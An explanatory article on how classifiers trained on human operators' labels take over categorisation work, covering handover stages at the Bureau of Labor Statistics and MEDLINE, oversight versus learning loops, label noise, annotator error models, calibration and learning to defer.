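# AI classifiers that learn from their human operators: handover, quality control, skill and accountability

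## People and classifiers in one workflow

Many organisations employ people to categorise items such as injury reports, medical scans, journal articles and social media posts. A growing number of them also use a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. It learns to reproduce the decisions staff have already recorded and takes over more and more of the cases. The staff who remain spend less time classifying and more time checking the classifier's answers.

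The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 written descriptions of work-related injuries and illnesses a year. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives a typical one. A sanitation worker was mopping the floor of a gym, "slipped on wet floor and fell", and fractured the right arm. Someone has to assign five codes to this description: 37-2011 for the occupation (janitor), 124 for the nature of the injury (fracture), 420 for the body part (arm), 4312 for the event (a fall from slipping) and 6624 for the source (a surface). Older slides by Measure, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, show the same report with different numbers for three of the five. A code is correct only under the codebook in force, and these most likely differ because the Bureau revised its codebook in between.

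Here, an operator is anyone who does this work or whose job is to check a machine's classifications. Operator labels are the codes that operators record, whether right or wrong. A fair number are wrong, and some reports have no obvious right answer. For example, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) mentions the job title "firefighter/paramedic", but the codebook has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. When the Bureau had a group of its regional coding experts code a random sample of 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed 70.4 percent of the time on average.

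That figure measures agreement (how often two classifications match), not accuracy (how often a classification is correct). When two experts differ, at least one of them is wrong, so experts who differ on 29.6 percent of codes must be wrong on at least half that, 14.8 percent, on average. Their error rate could be much higher, since two people can agree on the same mistake. A classifier that agreed perfectly with its operators would repeat their errors and be exactly as accurate as they are.

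Measuring accuracy requires a gold standard, a set of cases whose correct categories come from a more careful process than routine work. Measure describes how the Bureau made one. It hid the original codes of 1,000 cases and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it without conferring. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements, but gave up on the occupation code in two cases. Against this standard, the Bureau's routine process, including its reviewers, got 68.3 percent of occupation codes right and the classifier got 74.3 percent, according to Measure's slides. The gold standard still rests on human judgement, and in a case like the firefighter/paramedic, the panel is closer to choosing an answer than to finding the correct one.

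### The stages of a handover

Organisations seldom give a classifier all the cases at once. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said the usual plan is to keep people in place at the start, build confidence in the system, and then "incrementally release the human". This transfer of cases from operators to the classifier is called the handover, and in classification work it usually has four stages.

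| Stage | Whose answer stands | What operators see | What the organisation can save as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The operator's, on every case | The case alone; only the evaluators see the classifier's answers | Operator labels free of the machine's influence |
| Suggestions | The operator's, on every case | The case and the classifier's answer | Operator labels, many of them accepted suggestions |
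| Confident cases alone | The classifier's where it is confident, the operator's elsewhere | Mostly the cases the classifier was unsure of | Operator labels on hard cases, sometimes also the classifier's own answers |
| Audit only | The classifier's, unless an auditor changes it | A sample, or cases that matter most to users | Auditors' corrections and confirmations |

Running a classifier silently, with its answers hidden from staff, lets an organisation compare its answers with theirs before anyone relies on it. The Bureau came close to this. According to Oh's timeline, its classifier began as a tool "for review only", but a reviewer who consults the classifier sees its answer.

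A suggestion is a classifier's answer shown to an operator, who makes the final decision. Its timing matters partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer or to miss what it fails to flag. In *Note to Reviewer*, a study plan for the Bureau, Kaplan (2021) proposed giving online workers 24 fictional injury cases each. Some would see suggested job titles before choosing, while others would choose first and then have the chance to change their answer. The plan also varied whether the instructions described the program as highly accurate or still prone to mistakes. Timing also affects the training data, because the organisation can store an operator's independent label alongside the final one only if the operator chooses before seeing the suggestion.

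At the next stage the organisation sets a confidence threshold, an estimated probability above which the classifier's answer is accepted without an operator. Cases that fall below it, the residual cases, go to people. The Bureau applies the threshold to each code separately, so the classifier might assign "arm" in the gym report while a person codes the event. According to Measure, the 1.3 million cases in the training data at this stage already included both codes that trained staff had assigned and machine-assigned codes that staff had reviewed. Because new operator labels now come mostly from hard cases, Measure advises holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing.

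*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, moved from machine suggestions to human audit of machine indexing. MEDLINE indexers attach several subject headings to each article, a looser task than picking one code. In 2002 the library began showing them machine recommendations. Some experienced indexers ignored these, or looked only to make sure they had not missed a major topic. In 2011 the machine began indexing 14 journals, and people reviewed the results. Fully automatic indexing began as a pilot in 2019 and covered 40 percent of journals by 2021 and all of them in 2022.

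People now review about a third of the machine-indexed articles. The National Library of Medicine chooses them largely by what its users search for, such as clinical trials, systematic reviews, genes and proteins. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it means reviewers are less likely to see errors in less popular subjects. Few human indexers would make some of these errors. Giustini and colleagues cite 135 records to which the current model wrongly gave the heading *Malus*, the apple tree, because the word "apple" occurred in a figure of speech or a name.

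This history shows why it helps to ask separately who decides and who sees what. The National Library of Medicine's *How is MEDLINE indexing accomplished?* states that human indexers did the work "completely" until 2011. They made every decision, but for nine of those years they had machine recommendations on the screen. The library says it later trained its current model on millions of citations from 2007 to 2022. In the library's *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024), staff expected the new model's choice of headings to resemble "recent manual indexing" more closely than its predecessor's had. Some of that manual indexing must have followed machine recommendations.

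These stages describe what a model is permitted to do, which need not match what it is able to do. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) also proposes four stages but orders them by how good the model is compared with the experts: supervision, interaction, a "zone of uncertainty" where the relative strengths are unclear, and autonomy. It identifies two mistakes an organisation can make, giving autonomy to a model that makes overall results worse or withholding it from one that would have improved them. An organisation can also reverse its decision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics automatically assigned 94 percent of nature-of-injury codes in survey year 2019, 73 percent in 2020 and 95 percent in 2021 (*Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, 2025).

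### Learning loops and oversight

The phrase "human in the loop" can cover the people at all of these stages, but it doesn't distinguish between two different arrangements. In a learning loop, people's corrections go into the training data and improve the next model. Under oversight, people can stop or reverse a decision. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) combines the two, defining human-in-the-loop as a set of "human oversight mechanisms" that operate during data collection and training, among other stages.

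Suppose the classifier codes the gym accident as a fall from a height, and an operator changes it to a slip. The change is oversight if it alters the record, and part of a learning loop if the Bureau stores it and trains on it next year. One correction can be both, but an organisation can have either without the other. It can pay people to relabel last year's cases for training without changing any of last year's decisions, or let a supervisor reverse decisions without saving the reversals for training.

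Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" is harmful because, like "greenwashing", on which their title is modelled, it suggests a virtue, in this case safety, without anyone having to demonstrate it. They trace the loop to the remote control of machinery, where sensors report to a controller, commands travel back to the machine, and a person can intervene in that circuit. A decision system lacks this return path, since it takes in information from many places and its decisions do not routinely go back to them. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" receives information and normally need not act on it, so the phrase can make a person who is only informed sound like a person in control. They add that European data protection law gives certain rights only against decisions based solely on automated processing, which rewards companies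 for mentioning a human and doing nothing more.

They accept that learning from feedback is a genuine loop, but argue that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight", which seems right. A correction that improves next year's model doesn't help the person whose case the machine got wrong today unless someone also reverses the decision. They are less convincing when they add that systems of this kind are not "remotely close to deployment in consequential contexts". They mean interactive machine learning, and neither the Bureau nor the library appears to update its model with each correction. But both have for years used a slower loop, retraining from time to time on what their staff have recorded, and the National Library of Medicine says it uses feedback on the model's indexing to refine the model.

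The argument for keeping the phrase "human in the loop" is that it can have an exact meaning. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose that a human is *in* the loop only if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution. A human is *on* the loop if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override its output. The test is whether the process would still produce decisions if the person were absent. At the suggestion stage it would not, so the person is in the loop. Once the classifier settles confident cases alone, people are in the loop only for the remaining cases. An audit after the results take effect is weaker than either arrangement, because it can change how the system behaves in future but cannot prevent the original decision.

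Baum and Laux distinguish the gate from oversight. An operator who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, is a gate but not an overseer. An overseer in their sense must be prepared, positioned to monitor the process, and really able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use the phrase in the opposite way, for a system in which the machine decides and people correct it. When a physician decides and a machine advises, they call it AI-in-the-loop, while on Baum and Laux's definition that physician is the human in the loop. Because these two precise definitions conflict, it is safer to say "learning loop" or "oversight", depending on which is present. Natarajan and colleagues' distinction is still useful, because it changes what one should measure. A machine's accuracy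 is quite informative about a system in which the machine decides, but where people decide with its help, one should evaluate the result they reach together.

### The ironies of automation

The worry about skill is much older than these systems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. If the machine is there because human judgement was not good enough, a person who must judge its decisions has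 "an impossible task". Bainbridge also noted that former manual operators bring skills to monitoring that their successors will have had no chance to build, and that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

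Not all of this carries over to classification. An injury coder can put a difficult report aside and come back to it later, while a plant operator has to steady a chemical plant within seconds. But a plant in trouble usually sets off an alarm, whereas a wrong code looks just like a right one. Someone has to notice the error, and that takes the ability that coders used to maintain through practice. Losing such an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling.

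An organisation needs a way to check the quality of its classifications, because agreement between the classifier and the operators proves little when the classifier learned from them and they now see its answers. It also has to decide how much skill at classifying without the machine its staff should keep, and what kind of practice would keep it. Finally, it has to decide who is accountable for errors. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task also means assigning authority and responsibility for it. If the gym accident is recorded as a fall from a height, responsibility for the error might lie with the operator who accepted the code, the manager who set the threshold, the people whose old labels trained the model, or the organisation that put them all in one workflow.

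## How a classifier learns to reproduce its operators' decisions

Training starts with an archive of completed cases, each paired with the category an operator recorded for it. The entry for the gym accident contains its written description and its five codes.

A classifier needs the description as a list of numbers. According to Measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' earlier classifiers used ones and zeros to mark which words, pairs of words and four-letter fragments a report contained (fragments help with misspellings). A table of weights recorded how strongly each item counted for or against each code. For each code, the program added up the weights of the items present, then converted the totals into probabilities that summed to one. The neural network that Measure proposed as a replacement uses many layers of calculation instead of the single table, but it also produces a probability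 for each code.

At first the weights are arbitrary and the probabilities worthless. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a score called the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(yₙ | xₙ)

N is the number of stored cases, xₙ is the nth case, yₙ is its operator label, and p(yₙ | xₙ) is the model's current probability for that label. A case adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the operator's label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training stops when the loss no longer falls on cases held back for checking. The Bureau's version also adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the stored cases.

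This formula does not include the correct code. Suppose operators coded 700 of 1,000 reports as slips and 300 as trips, and the model cannot distinguish between the reports. If the model gives "slip" a probability p, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.76 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. In general, the loss is lowest when the probability of each code equals the share of operator labels with that code. An output of "slip, 0.7" is therefore an estimate that 70 percent of operators would record a slip, and it would be the same if all 700 slip labels were wrong. Likewise, a confidence threshold of 0.95 selects cases with a predicted agreement with operators of at least 95 percent, regardless of how accurate the operators are.

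### Scattered and shared errors

A classifier that has to give one answer normally gives the most probable code. Suppose that for a recurring type of accident, 70 percent of operators record the correct code and the other 30 percent are split evenly among six wrong codes, with 5 percent on each. A model that has learned these shares picks the correct code every time, although the average operator is right only 70 percent of the time. The model would still pick the correct code if only 30 percent of operators recorded it, as long as no wrong code had more than 10 percent.

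Now suppose the correct source of injury in the gym report is the floor, but 60 percent of operators habitually record the water that made it slippery. The model picks water every time, so it gets all of these cases wrong, whereas the operators got 40 percent of them right. Copying operators' decisions removes scattered errors but makes shared errors more frequent, and those errors can then enter the labels that train later models.

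Experiments with artificial errors show that a model can tolerate many random mistakes in its training labels. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed about half of the training labels to randomly chosen wrong digits. The error rate on new images rose only from 1.01 to 2.29 percent. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, it was 8.23 percent. However, learning from such noisy labels requires many more of them. They calculated that 60,000 labels, 80 percent of them wrong, carry about as much information as 1,148 correct ones, and in practice training on about 1,000 correct labels worked equally well.

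Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled digits for each correctly labelled one and still reached 91 percent accuracy. When they skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other. The worked example meets this condition.

The classifier improves on its operators by choosing the most probable answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on the answers of a single expert who answers at random a fixed share of the time does better than that expert if it favours its most probable answers strongly enough. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of a set of fictional facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A language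 model trained on their writing got over 80 percent of the facts right when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to its probabilities, it scored close to the experts' level.

Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) found that models coped well when 30 percent of labels were wrong, but were less resistant to the errors people are likely to make, such as misreading an image, than to uniformly random ones. This is plausible, since a confusingly worded report is likely to mislead many operators in the same way.

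The Bureau's classifier outperformed the routine process that supplied most of its labels, which suggests that a good part of that process's error was random. But the comparison can't rule out shared errors, because any convention the gold standard's experts shared with the routine coders would have counted as correct.

### Modelling individual operators

If the archive also shows who recorded each label, a model can account for differences between operators. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for patient records where clinicians make errors and nobody knows the true answer. Each operator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the operator records each possible category, given the true category. The difficulty is that the matrices and the correct answers are each needed to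 work out the other.

Agreement between operators can be enough to estimate how accurate each one is. Suppose operators A, B and C all code the same cases as slips or trips. Assume that slips and trips are equally common, that each operator is equally good at both, and that their errors are independent. A agrees with B on 66 percent of cases and with C on 66 percent, while B and C agree on 58 percent. Two operators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if a and b are the accuracies of A and B, then ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.66. Solving this equation together with those for the other two pairs gives accuracies of 90 percent for A and 70 percent for B and C.

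| True code | A records slip / trip | B records slip / trip | C records slip / trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 90% / 10% | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| Trip | 10% / 90% | 30% / 70% | 30% / 70% |

Suppose A now records a slip while B and C record a trip. A majority vote would label the accident a trip, but the method labels it a slip. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the accident was a slip and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if it was a trip, so the probability that it was a slip is 0.081 / 0.130, or 62 percent.

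With more categories and lopsided errors, the general rule is

P(true category is k | labels) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

where πₖ is how common category k is and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability, from operator j's matrix, of recording yⱼ when the truth is k. Dawid and Skene find the numbers with the EM algorithm, which they call "slow but sure". It can start from the majority vote as a provisional truth and count each operator's errors against it. It then uses the resulting matrices to recalculate the probable truth of every case, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

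*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) applied a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model to its original data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The ratings left almost no doubt about the category of 40 patients. Most wrong ratings were off by one point, and the model estimated that one anaesthetist put 31 percent of category 2 patients in category 3.

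Their second data set shows why a matrix is more useful than one accuracy score. Of five dentists looking for decay on X-rays, one recognised an estimated 91 percent of decayed teeth but only 69 percent of healthy ones. The other four recognised at least 90 percent of healthy teeth and between 41 and 71 percent of decayed ones.

The method depends on assumptions that the labels cannot confirm. The three equations above have another solution, in which A is right 10 percent of the time, B and C are right 30 percent of the time, and every slip is really a trip. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that choosing between the solutions requires something beyond the labels, such as an assumption that one particular annotator is informative.

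The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently is more troublesome. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators, two of whom tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when given each annotator's correct error rate. The operators who write "water" also agree with one another, so such a method would tend to rate them as reliable and the minority who write "floor" as unreliable.

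Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, used simulated annotators and found that Dawid and Skene's method recovered correct labels markedly better than majority voting and led to a better classifier. The gain was much smaller when Guan and colleagues tested a related method on real ophthalmologists grading diabetic eye disease. Its labels lowered the classifier's error rate only from 23.83 to 23.74 percent.

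Guan and colleagues improved accuracy by predicting each doctor's grades separately. The doctors graded photographs of the retina on a five-point scale. Two doctors grading the same image agreed only 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor grading the same image twice gave the same grade only 70.7 percent of the time. The researchers gave their network 31 sets of outputs, one for each of 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others together. All 31 share the earlier layers, so every label helps the network learn what to look for, while each set of outputs learns how its doctor or group grades. Averaging the 31 predictions cut the error rate to 21.86 percent, and learning how much weight to give each modelled doctor cut it to 20.58 percent. The test standard was a consensus of three retina specialists.

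Routine work often leaves only one operator label per case, so there are no agreement rates to compare. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, address this by training the classifier and the confusion matrices together. The classifier estimates the true category from the image, and the annotator's matrix converts that estimate into a prediction of the label the annotator would record. Many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the labels equally well, so the method selects the one with the least reliable annotators consistent with the labels. Tanno and colleagues prove that this finds the true matrices if the annotators are right often enough on average. They also assume that errors do not depend on the individual image, but a convention about wet floors breaks that assumption because it affects only one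 type of accident.

Models of individuals also work better for some people than for others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 sets of text ratings and found larger prediction errors for annotators who disagreed more with their peers. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. Such a model may therefore be least accurate for an operator who is alone in following the codebook.

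### When the disagreement is real

All these methods for estimating a true category assume that there is one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, caused by things like lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, and signal, which arises because the task draws on people's beliefs and experience. In injury coding, disagreement is mostly noise, though some cases, such as the "firefighter/paramedic", are really ambiguous. Disagreement about whether a post is offensive contains much more signal.

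Most archives probably contain both disagreement that reflects conviction and disagreement that doesn't. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves around 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, so a good deal of disagreement is not conviction. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

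An organisation that stores only the majority label loses the record of how much its coders disagreed. Suppose 60 percent of coders would call the "firefighter/paramedic" a firefighter, and nine coders vote on each such report. Firefighter will be the majority label on about 73 percent of these reports, so a model trained on the majority labels learns a probability of 0.73 instead of the 0.60 it would learn from the individual labels. With more voters the probability rises towards 1, making the model still more confident about cases on which people disagree.

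Majority votes can also contradict each other. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example of two sentences with similar content, only one of which the majority labelled hate speech. A model with a separate output for each annotator matched or beat the usual approach on seven subjective tasks, and its uncertainty followed the annotators' disagreement more closely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) did better still by modelling groups of annotators who tend to agree, which also requires far fewer models than one per annotator.

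*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and calls majority voting a site of demographic discrimination, because the larger group's judgement overrides the experience of minorities. This charge is serious when the task is to recognise abuse and few of the annotators belong to the groups being abused, but it has little bearing on tasks such as recording whether an arm is broken. In both kinds of work the organisation needs a single code or decision at the end, but if it keeps the individual labels, it can combine them after prediction, using a rule it can inspect and change.

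### What the record leaves out

A classifier learns least about cases its operators never saw. *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, from Britain's Office for National Statistics, reports that a model trained on 360,000 census records assigned 84 percent of occupation codes correctly on other census records. Models trained on both census and labour force data were correct 76, 69 and 61 percent of the time on three surveys outside their training data. Part of that drop may be due to more limited information, since for one of the surveys the model had only the job title. Beskorovainyi cites a product classifier that scored 97.4 percent on labelled test data but correctly coded only 41.4 percent of expenditure on new data from discount shops.

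The archive may also lack information that the operators used. In the system Beskorovainyi describes, annotators see each product's name and price, but the classifier receives only the name. When annotators base their decision on price, products with identical names can get different labels, and the classifier can only treat the difference as random. The same would happen if an injury coder phoned an employer to ask what the worker had slipped on but recorded only the code.

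The record also leaves out the operator's reasons for choosing a code, such as 4312 for a fall from slipping. A model can learn to predict this code from any words that tend to accompany it, so if most accidents in gyms were slips, the model would treat the word "gym" as evidence of slipping. The lack of reasons matters most when the codebook changes. A coder who knows why a case belongs in a category can apply a new definition at once. But Measure expected that new classification systems might force the Bureau back to manual coding until it had enough new labels, although it might be able to reuse parts of a neural network.

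### Operator labels or later outcomes

In some fields, later evidence gives a better answer than the operator's decision. A radiologist who reads a mammogram decides whether to recall the patient, and a biopsy may then show whether there is cancer. A classifier trained on recall decisions estimates how likely a radiologist is to recall the patient, while one trained on biopsy results estimates how likely the patient is to have cancer. The second classifier can learn signs that radiologists overlook, because it isn't trained to reproduce the mistakes they share.

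Biopsy results exist only for patients in whom somebody suspected breast cancer. If the developers count everyone else as healthy, each cancer that the radiologists missed goes into the training data as a healthy breast, and the model learns to miss similar cancers. Waiting a few years to see who develops cancer recovers some of these cases but makes the data older. Pathologists also have to interpret the biopsies, and Guan and colleagues note that they too disagree with one another.

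Sometimes the operator's decision changes the outcome. According to Guan and colleagues, early detection and treatment can reduce the risk of blindness from diabetic eye disease by 95 percent. A model trained to predict which patients later go blind would learn to rate many badly diseased eyes as low risk, because doctors had noticed and treated them. For detecting the disease, a specialist's grade is a better training target than whether the patient went blind.

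The correct code for an injury depends on the codebook, so nothing that happens to the worker afterwards will show whether a label was right. The only way to improve the labels the classifier learns from is to assign them more carefully.

### How many labels a pre-trained model needs

The models trained on the Bureau's 1.3 million coded cases and on the 360,000 census records had to learn nearly everything from those examples, including which words go together. A large language model has already learned from general text what floors, slips and fractures are, so it needs operator labels mainly to learn the codebook and the organisation's conventions. That should take fewer labels.

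*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this from subjective tasks such as recognising emotions. The researchers gave language models between 5 and 75 labelled examples, then asked them to label a case that was already among the examples, so the models only had to copy its label. The more capable models mostly did so when the label was genuine. When the researchers had substituted a random label, copying dropped sharply, and the answers were closer to the original label than to the random one. The models could also work out from a few examples, without being told, whether the labels assumed that a writer who used a reclaimed slur belonged to the group concerned.

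This is far from showing that 75 labels can replace 360,000. Chochlakis and colleagues describe ordinary classification from a handful of examples as rather poor on such tasks, although they tested models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Smaller classifiers trained on the corrected labels did improve, but in one version of this test the language model had also corrected the test labels, which makes improvement easier. Letting a model correct the archive is also risky. It flags labels that conflict with its own predictions, so it can flag labels that follow a sound local rule it has not encountered.

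Pre-training may add nothing when labels are plentiful. In Beskorovainyi's test on artificial product names, a simple model that uses short sequences of letters scored 0.997 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, scored 0.993 after training on the same labels and cost about 460 times as much to run. Lowmanstone and colleagues left large language models out of their comparison because, in early trials, the models were too expensive and predicted individual annotators' labels no better than existing methods.

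The saving is probably largest when a codebook is new and hardly any labels exist. Even then, the organisation needs operator labels to test whether the model follows the codebook, and using a bigger model does not reduce the number of labels needed for testing.

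## How cases pass from operators to the machine

A confidence threshold is useful only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on about 80 percent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8. To check calibration, evaluators sort test cases into bands by probability and count the correct answers in each band.

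A single average can hide poor calibration. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to half its cases and 0.6 to the other half, but gets 75 percent of each half right. Its average probability, 0.75, matches its accuracy, yet the probabilities don't help determine which cases it should take.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. A classifier trained on operator labels can be well calibrated against those labels but overconfident against a gold standard. If codes with a probability of 0.95 match the gold standard only 88 percent of the time, the organisation should treat 0.95 as 0.88.

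*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes another, cruder signal for large language models, obtained by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. That count isn't a probability, so someone has to measure how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

### Searching for a threshold

Measure describes a simple search for the probability threshold above which the classifier's code should replace the operator's. It needs a gold standard that the classifier has not trained on, with the operators' original codes still on file. The search tries different thresholds between 0 and 100 percent. For each one, it uses the classifier's code wherever its probability is above the threshold and the operator's code everywhere else, then counts how many of the resulting codes are correct. It keeps the threshold that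 gives the most correct codes.

Suppose a gold standard of 1,000 cases gives these results:

| Classifier's probability | Cases | Classifier correct | Operators correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 388 | 368 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 220 | 210 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 152 |
| Below 0.60 | 150 | 60 | 90 |

Operators alone get 820 cases right, and the classifier alone gets 808. A threshold of 0.95 gives 840 correct codes, 0.80 gives 850 and 0.60 gives 838, so the search picks 0.80. Below this threshold, operators do better than the classifier. More accurate operators would raise the threshold, and a better classifier would lower it.

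In this example, a classifier that is worse than the operators overall still improves the result. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' gold standard, by contrast, the classifier beat the routine process on all five codes, by 2.8 percentage points for the part of the body and 9.5 for the event. Operators may still do better on the cases it is unsure of, so its higher overall accuracy alone doesn't justify giving it every case.

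In the search, the thresholds 0.80 and 0.95 differ by only ten correct codes, which could easily be chance, so the chosen threshold is worth checking on fresh cases. The search also counts every error equally, although missing a fatal injury may matter more than confusing a wet floor with a dry one.

### Learning to defer

A single threshold ignores which cases operators are good at. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proposes learning to defer, a method that trains a model to account for the accuracy of the person who would receive the case.

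Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a version on which much later work builds. It has a classifier h, which picks a category, and a rejector r, which decides who handles the case: the classifier if r(x) = 0, the operator if r(x) = 1. If y is the correct category and m is the operator's answer, the loss is

L(h, r) = average of [ 1{r(x) = 0} × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} × 1{m ≠ y} ]

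Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is therefore the error rate of the whole system, counting only the answer of whoever handled each case. It is lowest when the classifier picks the most probable category and the rejector sends a case to the operator whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x)

The left side is the operator's chance of being right on a case like this one, and the right side is the classifier's.

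A count of errors is hard to train on, because it usually doesn't move when the weights change slightly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more category and minimise a smoother loss:

Loss = −ln p(y | x) − 1{m = y} × ln p(defer | x)

The first term rewards the model for assigning probability to the correct category. The second rewards it for assigning probability to deferral, but only in cases that the operator got right. Suppose that for some type of report the most likely code has a 60 percent chance of being correct, while operators are right 80 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives that code a probability of 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, and deferral a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. Deferral has the higher probability, so the case goes to an operator.

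Because the classifier and the rejector train together, the classifier can give up accuracy on cases that operators handle well to gain accuracy on the others. This helps most when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag trained a system on 2,000 photographs with a simulated expert that could identify five of the ten categories. The system reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 62.3 percent for a method that modeled the classifier's and the expert's confidence separately. In a test that drew the expert's answers from real crowdworkers' labels, the gain was smaller, 96.3 percent against 95.1.

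Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a classifier trained in this way is weakest on the cases it usually defers. If half the staff are off sick, it has to take cases it never properly learned. They train the classifier on all cases and model the experts' errors separately, which seems safer wherever staffing varies. Staff turnover is also a problem. In MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in*, Sontag said that the system would need some onboarding to learn a new expert's strengths and weaknesses.

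Better overall accuracy can also come with worse treatment of one group. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, using a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. They measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 when the two were combined by comparing their confidence. Their own method did not do significantly better. An organisation therefore has to check the combined system for each group, even if its operators are fair.

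### When operator labels serve as the truth

Most archives contain the operator's answer m but not the correct category y. In learning to defer, the term 1{m ≠ y} equals 1 when the operator is wrong. If m is used in place of y, the term becomes 1{m ≠ m}, which is always zero, so the system can reach a perfect score by deferring every case.

The smoother loss has the same flaw. When m replaces y, its second term rewards deferral on every case, and the loss is lowest when deferral has a probability of 0.5. The categories share the remaining 0.5, so none of them can be more probable than deferral.

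The obvious fix is to add a penalty for using operators' time. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.05 for every deferral. The expected penalty for using the classifier is its probability of disagreeing with the operator, so the system should defer when predicted agreement is below 95 percent. This is an ordinary confidence threshold, and the system has learned nothing about where operators are weak. Madras and colleagues prove the general result that if the person's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to rejecting uncertain cases at a fixed penalty.

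To learn that, the rejector needs cases with both an operator's answer and an independently established correct one. The Bureau's gold standard has 1,000 such cases, which are probably too few to teach it about rare kinds of injury. Mozannar and Sontag made up for a limited supply by training a model on 5,000 images to predict when annotators would be wrong, then using its predictions for 50,000 images that had a correct label but no annotator's answer.

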